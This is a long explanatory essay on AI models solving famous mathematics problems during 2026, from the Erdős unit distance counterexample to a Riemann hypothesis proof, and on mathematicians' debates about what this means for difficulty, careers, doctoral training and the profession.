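OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this question, or made it available to the public. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof.

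An AI wrote the prompt, which OpenAI reproduces in full. The instructions were to prove or disprove the stronger form of the conjecture, and partial progress would not count. Even a lower exponent in the upper bound would have been insufficient, though OpenAI says this would have been a major advance. The model replied with a disproof of about three pages. People at OpenAI examined it carefully only after a separate AI grading system had rated it very likely correct.

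Alon and colleagues describe the mathematics as generated "in one shot", meaning that nobody guided the model towards the answer. The phrase leaves open how many attempts OpenAI made, and the company later measured its models' success rate on the problem. After the first answer, people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation. OpenAI's paper is a further edited version with added references and background, but it also prints the model's first answer word for word. Readers cannot see the model's full reasoning, because OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a rewritten summary.

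Sellke and Sawhney asked Litt to check the proof because he knew Golod–Shafarevich towers. He writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Other outside mathematicians, including several number theorists, also confirmed it. The companion paper's bibliography gives 9 May as the date Bloom's web page was visited, which suggests that work on the paper had begun at least 11 days before the announcement.

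The nine authors did not all check the proof equally closely. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, and his commentary is about AI's abilities instead. The strongest evidence that the proof is correct is that specialists in the relevant area understood it well enough to rebuild it in a simpler way, and that Sawin then sharpened every step. Wang thinks it helped that the final argument was short, since people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

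Computer checking came after the announcement. Kevin Buzzard, who has long argued that mathematicians should use Lean, recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that his first question was whether a Lean version existed. There wasn't one then, but on 26 May he heard about one from Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist and the chief science officer of the AI company Logical Intelligence.

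Two days later Logical Intelligence announced the result in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026). Its AI system, Aleph Prover, had produced a Lean proof of 33,087 lines. The proof assumed two textbook theorems, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and a related bound by Shafarevich, because Lean's library did not yet contain them. Lean cannot check whether such assumptions are stated correctly, so mathematicians had to compare them with the textbooks. Buzzard found errors in an early version, and Aleph Prover corrected them.

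*Erdos90*, by the GitHub user plby, also contains a Lean proof of the counterexample. It answers Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a challenge in the lean-eval collection. A third project, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, contains a complete Lean proof of a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, using only Lean's standard axioms. Alpöge's argument gives more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for every constant C, which refutes the stronger form of Erdős's conjecture but not the weaker one.

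## Was it a special case, or a sign that AI would overtake mathematicians?

In May 2026, mathematicians had good reasons to treat the unit distance result as a special case. It was a counterexample to a conjecture that most specialists believed, and it combined known ideas that few people had a reason to combine. Those reasons still explain the May result fairly well, but by December AI was no longer limited to results of that kind. An OpenAI model had produced results on hundreds of open problems, and most of those results were not counterexamples. A mathematician at Anthropic had also proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

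### Why it looked like a special case

Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. His reaction drew on a comparison with the distinct distances problem. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had brought unexpected tools into geometry for that problem, and other mathematicians then used them on many further questions. The unit distance conjecture remained open, so a proof seemed to need another idea as important as theirs. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers writes that he could imagine the model finding a counterexample by luck, but he does not claim that it did.

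Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a human discoverer would have had to meet:

- spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture;
- try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had often said that he believed it;
- expect something from generalising Erdős's grid to other number fields, and explore them at length;
- know enough advanced number theory to see that existing theorems about towers of fields would finish the argument.

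Few people were likely to meet all four. Bloom thinks the model met them because AI combines "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of technical tools. He also thinks the result contains no powerful new geometric method, so mathematicians learned less about geometry from it than they would have from a proof.

Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes that experts like the paper's nine authors would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's solution. But without the model's answer, nobody had a reason to bring them together. If Wood is right, the model solved the problem first because mathematicians had not given it enough attention, not because they lacked the ability.

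Nobody can run that experiment now. Jacob Tsimerman's failed search for a counterexample is slight evidence against her view, but the search was too brief to meet Bloom's first condition.

Daniel Litt asks how many other famous problems have short answers that specialists have overlooked. He cites the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, which had looked hard until Zeev Dvir and Hao Huang, respectively, proved them with short, clever arguments. Litt thinks such cases have been rare but suspected in May that mathematicians were "about to find out about quite a few more". He suggests that specialists may miss these answers because they have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they do not know. Either would mean that specialisation has caused mathematicians to miss some good results.

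Litt did not expect this to explain everything. In his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, well-known problems usually need new theory, and many people work on long programmes instead of single problems. AI had changed little there by May, though he did not expect that to last.

The construction also seemed hard to apply to other problems. Will Sawin tried to extend it to the distinct distances problem and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both. Each suitable prime ideal at least doubles the number of choices in the unit distance problem, but in the distinct distances problem a prime ideal of size P helps only by a factor of about 1 + 1/P, which is 1.01 when P is 100. These gains are too small to offset what the construction loses as the fields grow.

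### How Gowers measures difficulty

Gowers runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, and he and three colleagues have tried to say what makes a problem difficult. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Gowers replaces the program with hints to an expert. A proof is difficult if an expert would need a long set of hints to reconstruct it.

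Gowers suggests a measure more like 2^k + t than the length of the hints alone, where k is that length in bits, or yes-or-no choices, and t is the time an expert needs to finish the proof once the hints are known. The 2^k term is included because an expert without the hints could try every possibility. It doubles with each extra bit, and is 1,024 for 10 bits, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30.

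Good hints also reduce t. Suppose an expert would need a million units of time with no hints, but only 1,000 with a 10-bit hint. The measure then falls from 1,000,001 to 2,024. An eleventh bit would add 1,024 to the first term and could cut t by at most 1,000.

Gowers applies the idea to the unit distance conjecture with three hints. The first is to look for a counterexample. He argues that this hint should count for more than the one bit needed to choose between a proof and a counterexample, because it is surprising and he had never thought of disproving the conjecture. In information theory, a hint that the expert gave a 1 in 16 chance of being right is worth four bits, so it multiplies the first term by 16 instead of 2.

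His next hint is to take the best known construction and generalise it. Mathematicians do this so often that the hint would need very few bits. It would lead an expert from Erdős's grid to the Gaussian integers, and from there to larger number systems of the same type.

Sawin suggested the last hint, which is to let the degree of the number fields grow while keeping the primes bounded. This is less routine, though Gowers thinks it would be fairly short for someone already working with number fields. Sawin thought the hint would help a lot but probably would not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise.

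Gowers doesn't say how many bits each hint would take. If they took 4, 6 and 10 bits, for example, someone guessing blindly would face about a million combinations. Another five-bit hint would raise that to about 34 million. He thinks the real total is fairly small, because much of the proof was already in the literature and an expert could look it up. He thinks Guth and Katz's proof would have needed many more hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He admits that he is "speculating wildly", and without actual bit counts the measure can clarify such a comparison but not settle it.

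The measure also helps assess Wood's argument. Her experts would have met specifically to find a counterexample, so they would already have had the first hint. That hint was very useful to people who trusted Erdős, but much less useful to a model that OpenAI had told to prove or disprove the conjecture.

Because of this doubling, a computer that is a thousand times faster can search blindly through only about ten more bits of hints. If AI only guessed faster than people, it would soon get stuck on harder proofs. It could go much further if it also guessed better. Gowers wrote that AI's advantage would stay limited to certain types of problem only if it searched for hints much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

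### Why others saw a sign

Arul Shankar found evidence in the chain of thought that the result was more than luck. The model ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Shankar thinks this points to some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try unlikely approaches and a preference for constructions. He calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious, and concludes that AI models are no longer just helpers.

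A passage that Alon and colleagues quote from the chain of thought supports him. The model wrote that an extreme arrangement of points might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Tsimerman had found this growing degree too frightening to pursue.

Tsimerman thinks AI may be able to "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. He doesn't consider this reliably true yet, but thinks the result might foreshadow it. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once they have seen it, a warning that applies to any attempt to list the hints afterwards, including Gowers's.

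Noga Alon considers the explanations less important than the fact that AI succeeded where "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed". AI had also improved quickly. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Litt said in January that models were then roughly at the level of a contest problem.

Gowers was relieved about the May result but not confident that the relief would last. He bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The clearest evidence for this would be proofs of statements that specialists already believed and had worked on for years, especially long proofs or proofs with new ideas.

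### July and August

The first good test came on 10 July, 51 days after the announcement, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if no single line in a network is the only connection between two parts, the network has a collection of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. Alberto reports that the model returned a proof after about an hour, although its prompt called for at least eight hours of work. The proof was a clear exception to the idea that AI could solve famous problems only by finding counterexamples, and it came from a model that the public could use.

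Three of the four July results that Alberto describes were disproofs, like the result in May. They showed that the Jacobian conjecture, the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the Maxwell conjecture are false.

On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It said each one solved or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. The results came from an early version of its Astra model, and the computing needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's public prices.

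Eleven days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that it was now clear to him that large language models (LLMs) were not just good at finding counterexamples. He singled out two of the ten results. One was the first non-sofic group, a group whose structure finite permutations cannot approximate. The other was about joining every pair of points with a line in one of k colours. The model showed that the number of points needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour grows faster than exponentially in k, a result Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

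Both of these results involved showing that something exists, an unusual group in one case and a colouring that avoids such triangles in the other. That is similar to finding an arrangement of points with many unit distances, so the two results are less clear evidence than the July proof about which explanation is right.

Gowers still did not think that LLMs were better than all humans at every part of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would already have produced far more results. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Alberto, said the company had tried other major problems without success. He added that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

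### The October release

On 6 October, eight weeks after Gowers's post, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given a newer internal model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the figures within days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarised the early corrections.

| Feature of the release | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
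| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78, or 21% of the 372 |
| Papers whose main result had been checked in Lean | 300 of 719, or 42% |
| Papers withdrawn in the first days | 3 |
| Papers repaired in the first days | 14 |
| Average computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

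Even without the counterexamples, 294 results would remain, so AI can do more than find counterexamples. It may still be better at finding them than at proving theorems. Testing that would require knowing how many of the 4,000 problems had counterexamples, which OpenAI's totals don't include.

The model produced something publishable for about 9% of the 4,000 problems, and full solutions for about 6%. Wood had warned in May that a single success doesn't show how often an AI claims a proof and is wrong. The total number of problems provides some of that context, but in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. Without knowing how the problems were chosen, readers can't tell whether 9% is high or low.

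Brute force probably doesn't explain most of the successes. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the figure of three hours, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost about as much as a success, each published result would have cost closer to $1,000 to $11,000. That is still far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

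In August, Quanta Magazine reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, and that mathematicians were trying to work out what made those problems unusual. The October release weakened the idea that Erdős's problems were a special case, because its results came from most broad areas of mathematics. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the list contained almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

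Some of the results confirmed what specialists already believed. One was a proof that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms that use very little memory (L = BPL). Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that the truth of this statement was never in serious doubt and that a whole subcommunity had been trying to prove it. So neither a mistaken belief nor a lack of attention can explain why people had failed.

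### The quasi-Riemann theorem

The most celebrated October result concerned the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

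Before October, nobody could rule out zeros anywhere in the strip except in a sliver at the edge that narrows further up. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that there are none with real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so there are none below 1/8 either, which means a quarter of the strip has no zeros. OpenAI also published a Lean proof.

The theorem limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from its predicted value. The error is at most about x^(7/8), whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give about x^(1/2). When x is 10¹⁶, these come to about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, leaving aside smaller factors. The new bound is the first with a fixed exponent below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences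 already follow from this weaker version.

Other mathematicians were just as impressed. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts, had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". The theorem fits Gowers's bet very well because it has a long proof, rather than being a counterexample, and number theorists had wanted it for generations.

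It was also an exception within the release. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average cannot be used to estimate how much computing it took.

The proof supports one part of the special-case argument, that AI is good at connecting known ideas. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones, and partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed. Bloom and Gowers had described the same strength in May but had not foreseen how far it could go. Roman Sauer saw something similar elsewhere in the release. One of his favourite tricks appeared in the solutions of two very different problems, and he called those solutions "deeply creative".

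At least one of the model's October proofs, that of the Unique Games Conjecture, contained unfamiliar parts. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is too hard to compute in general. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had spent many years trying to prove it. In messages that Aaronson quotes, she complains that the paper is almost impossible to read without AI help, but says it contains "a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical device at the centre of the proof. She still thinks a more natural proof may exist. These were first impressions from the night of the release, but they are evidence against the view that AI only rearranges what people already know.

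### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, 45 days after the quasi-Riemann theorem, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, and he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that only one of the seven had been solved at the start of 2026.

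The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The paper also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a given number, such as remainder 1 when divided by 4.

None of the reasons for calling the unit distance result a special case applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and it is true, so no false belief had misled them. It was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and generations of experts had given it their full attention. Wood's explanation may still be right about the unit distance conjecture, but gathering the right people for a month would hardly have been enough to prove the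 Riemann hypothesis.

The proof's length is a poor measure of its difficulty in Gowers's sense, because a computer proof spells out every step, while an expert might need only a few hints. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. That version is a little more than twice as long as the first Lean proof of the unit distance counterexample. Line counts depend heavily on style and on what Lean's library already contains, so the comparison doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis was only twice as hard.

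The proof also doesn't show clearly what AI can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The May and October results are better evidence of that, since nobody guided OpenAI's model towards its answer in May and most of the October results needed only one prompt. The November proof is more useful for judging how hard a problem AI can help to solve. Together, these results leave little doubt that Gowers won his bet.

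Gowers had also pointed out in May that, besides solving problems, mathematicians build theories, choose definitions and decide which questions are worth asking. Nicholas Williams made a similar point in Proofs and Prompts after the October release, though he thought the ability to solve problems would no longer set mathematicians apart. None of the results from May to November tests these other skills directly, because people had already posed the famous problems. Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at those skills too.

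Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends the human role differently. Writing two weeks after the Riemann proof, he objects that the usual question, "What will happen to mathematics?", turns mathematicians into spectators. He wants them to decide for themselves which mathematics matters. His argument is about who should choose, so it could hold even if AI became better at choosing.

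## What did mathematicians fear for their careers and their students?

Mathematicians mainly feared that there would be fewer jobs, that doctoral training would no longer serve a purpose, that they would lose the pleasure of solving problems, and that they would spend their working lives supervising machines. The chip.pl article had listed similar worries without naming anyone who felt them. Named mathematicians voiced them much more openly in the following week, and by October many worried most about graduate students. Funding and doctoral admissions fell, but the report that gives the figures doesn't attribute the declines to AI. The evidence that AI is shrinking the profession therefore consists of testimony and one survey of what young mathematicians expect.

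### The second half of July

Levent Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable model, appeared on 19 July. The conjecture goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller's work in 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which compute new coordinates for a point from its old ones by adding and multiplying. In one dimension, a polynomial with the same nonzero slope everywhere is a straight line, so one can always recover the input from the output. In higher dimensions, a number called the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope and measures how much the map stretches small regions. Mathematicians had conjectured that if this number is the same everywhere and nonzero, one can still recover the input.

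Alpöge's map has determinant −2 at every point but sends three points to the same place, as Roytburg explains in Fortune. Nobody can tell from that output which of the three was the input, so the conjecture is false. The formula was short enough to fit in a social media post, and people had already checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. By lunch his department at Imperial College was talking about nothing else.

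Buzzard was delighted, but he told Roytburg that AI still could not write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps between steps with plausible text and, unlike a human colleague, have no reputation to lose. He also said AI was "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones it produced were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Akhil Mathew, who was worried about junior mathematicians, felt that an explanation was missing. He said one could check that the counterexample was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

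Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told Howlett that several leading mathematicians soon met on a blog to understand why the conjecture fails, and found the answer fascinating. Vakil called this "only a happy story", because human understanding had grown. It was less happy for people looking for work. Howlett notes that a few months earlier, a result like this would have been enough to get a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job, which can become permanent.

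Jacob Tsimerman, one of the companion paper's nine authors, received a Fields Medal on 23 July and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI the next day that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he said AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years.

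Tsimerman's main reason was the speed of improvement. People had said that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could solve contest problems but would never do research. He expected the latest claim, that AI cannot build theories, to fail too. In his Fields Medal lecture a few days later, he predicted that AI would also propose conjectures and useful definitions. He told the audience that some version of today's mathematics would be lost, "and it's ok to grieve that", according to the mathematics magazine Plus (2026). Plus mistakenly names Google DeepMind as his new employer, but adds that he remains a professor in Toronto and is stepping away only temporarily.

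Tsimerman thinks the dangers of AI extend well beyond mathematics, and has written a classification of the ways it could cause human extinction. He thinks mathematicians could help by proving that complex systems of AI agents will not behave in unintended ways. He made the announcement while he had the public's attention because he wanted to direct other people into AI safety.

Many colleagues were angry. Several told Howlett that Tsimerman was irresponsibly feeding young people's worst fears and was naive to think he could change OpenAI from inside. Some thought he should not have received the medal if he was about to leave research. Michael Harris of Columbia University said that such a prediction from a Fields medallist was "guaranteed to discourage people from going into mathematics". These complaints mostly concern the prediction's effect, and they could be justified even if it is correct.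 Tsimerman answered that mathematicians should not treat true but frightening statements as taboo. By December, his claims about proving theorems looked much stronger than in July, but nobody had yet properly tested his claims about conjectures and definitions.

### Fewer jobs

Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who has worked with Google's AI team, told Howlett in July that "the whole system is going to collapse" and that the remaining jobs would go to people who adapt. He now opens his talks with a slide on the "five stages of AI grief".

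Howlett also asked PhD students at a congress reception whether they would press a button to stop AI from doing mathematics, and they split roughly in half. Hami Mehrabi expected AI to make it harder to become a mathematician. Denisse Escobar Parra of the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected fewer jobs but would bet on her own ability to get one. Most of the others refused to give their names because they thought their opinions could harm their careers. On 9 August, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, by the Caltech student Tasmin Chu, listed the concern that early-career mathematicians would "leave en masse in the next 5 years".

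AI could reduce the number of jobs even if it couldn't do them, as long as politicians believed it could. Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Vakil, whose society's members were already losing grants and visas, also feared that talk of AI "eating" mathematics would become another excuse for cuts.

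Federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by about 72% under the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation, according to Roytburg, who writes that this happened "even before AI threatened their work". PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15% in autumn 2026, the second yearly drop in a row, though Roytburg doesn't say whether that covers mathematics alone. George Washington University planned to admit no funded doctoral students in mathematics. American universities usually choose their autumn intake in the preceding winter and spring, so they probably made most of these decisions before the unit distance result, which would affect admissions in 2027 at the earliest.

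Academic jobs were already scarce. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives rough figures, apparently for science and engineering as a whole. About 53% of new PhDs leave academia immediately, another 17% leave after some years of early-career research, and 30% get a permanent post. If mathematics is similar, most doctoral students would leave academia even if AI made no difference.

The best arguments against a collapse hold even if AI is good at mathematics. Geordie Williamson, who has written papers with AI companies, finds it hard to believe that teaching positions will fall significantly, because engineers and doctors still have to learn mathematics, and smartphones and Google did not change that. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both members of the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), add that universities change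 slowly, and that donors pay for a noticeable share of posts through endowments that universities generally cannot use for anything else. They also point out that people who leave academia with a mathematics PhD have usually found good jobs.

Etingof and Gerovitch dated their essay 5 October, the day before OpenAI's large release, and nothing in the release refutes their arguments. But those arguments are stronger for existing posts than for future ones. An endowed chair helps a new PhD only when it falls vacant, and the demand for teachers doesn't guarantee that universities will keep paying them to do research. Their point about jobs outside academia is weaker, since AI may reduce the demand for analytical work there too. Drew Sutherland told Howlett that mathematicians might be "the canary in the coal mine".

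### What a doctorate is for

Tsimerman's own training shows what a mathematics doctorate usually involves. He spent his first eight months at Princeton reading theory and becoming more anxious, until he begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. Sarnak gave him one he could solve, and they published the proof together. "Your first paper seems impossible to write," Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine, but afterwards he knew he could do research. Sarnak then gave him much harder problems. Every few months Tsimerman reported that he had made no progress, and Sarnak said "Great" and handed him another. Sarnak wanted him to learn where the difficulties lie, and thinks people learn this best by trying, failing and trying again.

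AI could interfere with both parts of this training. It can solve the manageable problems that advisers give beginners, and students can turn to it whenever they are stuck on a hard one. In August, The Decoder quoted Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London as saying that the best models were already at least as good in his area as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". Vakil worried that a generation used to shortcuts would never go through the long periods of being stuck that he considers necessary. Sutherland still saw value in having an expert check and direct AI's work, but didn't know how to train such experts or whether young people would want to become them.

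Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students. He fears that a student starting a conventional project now would be preparing for a career that may not exist, and said he didn't know what to do with one who is "not very AI motivated". If many advisers made the same choice, fewer people would train as mathematicians even if universities had money for them, and the fear would be partly self-fulfilling.

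The mathematician Tarik Aougab drew the opposite conclusion. In September, he complained in *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) that several senior colleagues could happily imagine a world without professional mathematicians because they had given so little thought to the young. He had heard of advisers who told students to stop learning mathematics the old way. He writes that this is as misguided as giving up integration would have been when the program Mathematica came out. Advisers know a lot of mathematics, but they have no more experience than their students of learning it in a world with AI.

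Aougab recommends that students keep working through textbooks and exercises, alone and together, while following what AI can do in their field. He also advises them to practise explaining mathematics to other people and to compare their pay and working conditions. He wants to preserve the time and money that let people think about mathematics, and sees the profession as only one way to provide them. He writes that the end of the profession might not be so bad if something like a universal basic income gave people the time instead. He and Tsimerman disagree more about whether to keep training people than about whether the profession is in danger.

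### Losing the pleasure of solving problems

In early May, before OpenAI announced its result, Tsimerman wrote on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly because they like solving problems, and that many of them might not want to continue if AI took that away. He was partly describing himself. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians may talk about truth and beauty, but when they are absorbed in a problem, "you just want to win".

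On two occasions, GPT 5.6 Pro solved at the first attempt a problem that Timothy Gowers had already spent considerable time on. He was glad to have the answers, but he found it strange and not very pleasant to have "the rug pulled out from under my feet." Williamson opened his talk at the congress in July with a similar complaint from Zhiwei Yun of MIT, who cares about the journey as well as the result: "AI is destroying my journey." Williamson is among the mathematicians more enthusiastic about AI, but he told Howlett that he would press a button to make it go away, because everything was happening too fast.

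Daniel Litt and Kirwin Hampshire drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same thought experiment. Litt imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. He thinks a mathematician there would be "unbelievably excited" and immediately start asking questions, beginning with the Riemann hypothesis and their own favourite problems. Hampshire imagines an author in a library that already contains every possible masterpiece. Whenever the author begins a story, a "demonic Master Librarian" finishes it in a million variations. Hampshire thinks the author would probably keep writing, but sees no reason to put anyone through it.

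Litt imagines the mathematician as a reader who wants to understand, while Hampshire imagines an author who wants to make something new. For Hampshire, creating mathematics is one way people have "encountered the divine", and no explanation of someone else's proof can replace it. He dismisses the idea that mathematicians can still write proofs for fun, which he sees as an attempt at reassurance. More capable AI would improve the library Litt describes and worsen the one Hampshire describes, so progress since the summer cannot settle their disagreement.

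Mathematicians can also leave a field because someone solves its problems too quickly. William Thurston described in 1994 how he had caused this as a young man in the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved several dramatic theorems but explained his ideas less successfully, and other mathematicians left the area. Gowers fears that AI could have the same effect on most of mathematics, with the literature growing enormously while the communities that understand it disappear. He calls this the "possible destruction of mathematical culture".

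### From proving to supervising

Some mathematicians already supervise AI and like it. Saha spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken him weeks, and felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra too. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, which searches the literature, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts. But he chooses the project and the methods, and wants AI to help him process his own ideas faster "rather than replace" them. Both men still decide what to work on, unlike a mathematician left only to check a machine's ideas.

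In a public lecture at the congress on 24 July, Terence Tao gave the most detailed account of what mathematicians might do instead of proving theorems. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research at a reasonable cost, and then asks what mathematicians want.

Mathematicians have several goals, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often found a new technique, which other people studied and which eventually reached the textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore reward solving problems and advance their other goals too. Tao thinks AI changes this, because a company can try to solve problems without pursuing the other goals.

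Tao divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the early stages most, so proofs will pile up waiting for the later ones, and "proof scarcity" will give way to "proof abundance". He wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing the definitive version. He would also restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, because getting the homework right isn't enough to make someone a mathematician.

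One of OpenAI's August results supports his description. The model constructed a non-sofic group by bridging a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly simplified the proof and built on it. Thom said the new concepts emerged only when people engaged with the proof, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*.

Roughly 40 mathematicians discussed the same question in early August at a meeting in OpenAI's offices, which Tsimerman had helped to organise. They were to assume that AI would eventually become robustly superhuman at research. In a talk called "The End of Mathematics", Litt described a scenario in which AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to support human experts, and their expertise is "totally lost". He considers this extreme outcome unlikely but wants mathematicians to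 act against it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, another organiser, described other possibilities the participants discussed. Mathematics might become like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, like physics, with AI models as the particle accelerators, or like museum curation, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. Tsimerman said that mathematicians had not agreed on what they wanted. Only the curator's job closely resembles the supervising role that some of them dread, but in all three futures AI would do much of the work that mathematicians do now.

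### Reassurance that depended on AI's limits

Several people tried to calm the profession by pointing to what AI could not yet do, but AI had passed some of those limits by December. Buzzard doubted that AI could produce long proofs, and 11 weeks later OpenAI had a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function. His remark about AI's poor questions may still be right. In August, Trefor Bazett wrote that AI was "not close" to replacing human researchers. The Decoder mentioned this alongside the fact that AI had solved none of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which stopped being true within weeks.

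The August essay published by Schneier on Security gave the fullest argument that the gloom was premature. It sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and found that none of them needed an extensive new theory. Mathematicians often make progress by identifying the objects that matter to a question and building a theory around them, which AI was still weak at. The essay therefore called AI "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

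The October theorem about the zeta function fits the essay's distinction between combining known ideas and creating new ones, though the Unique Games proof fits it less well. But if AI can get that far by combining known ideas, its reliance on them no longer shows that experienced mathematicians are far ahead. The essay predicted that AI would develop the missing creativity, perhaps in months and perhaps in decades, with a guess of "sooner rather than later".

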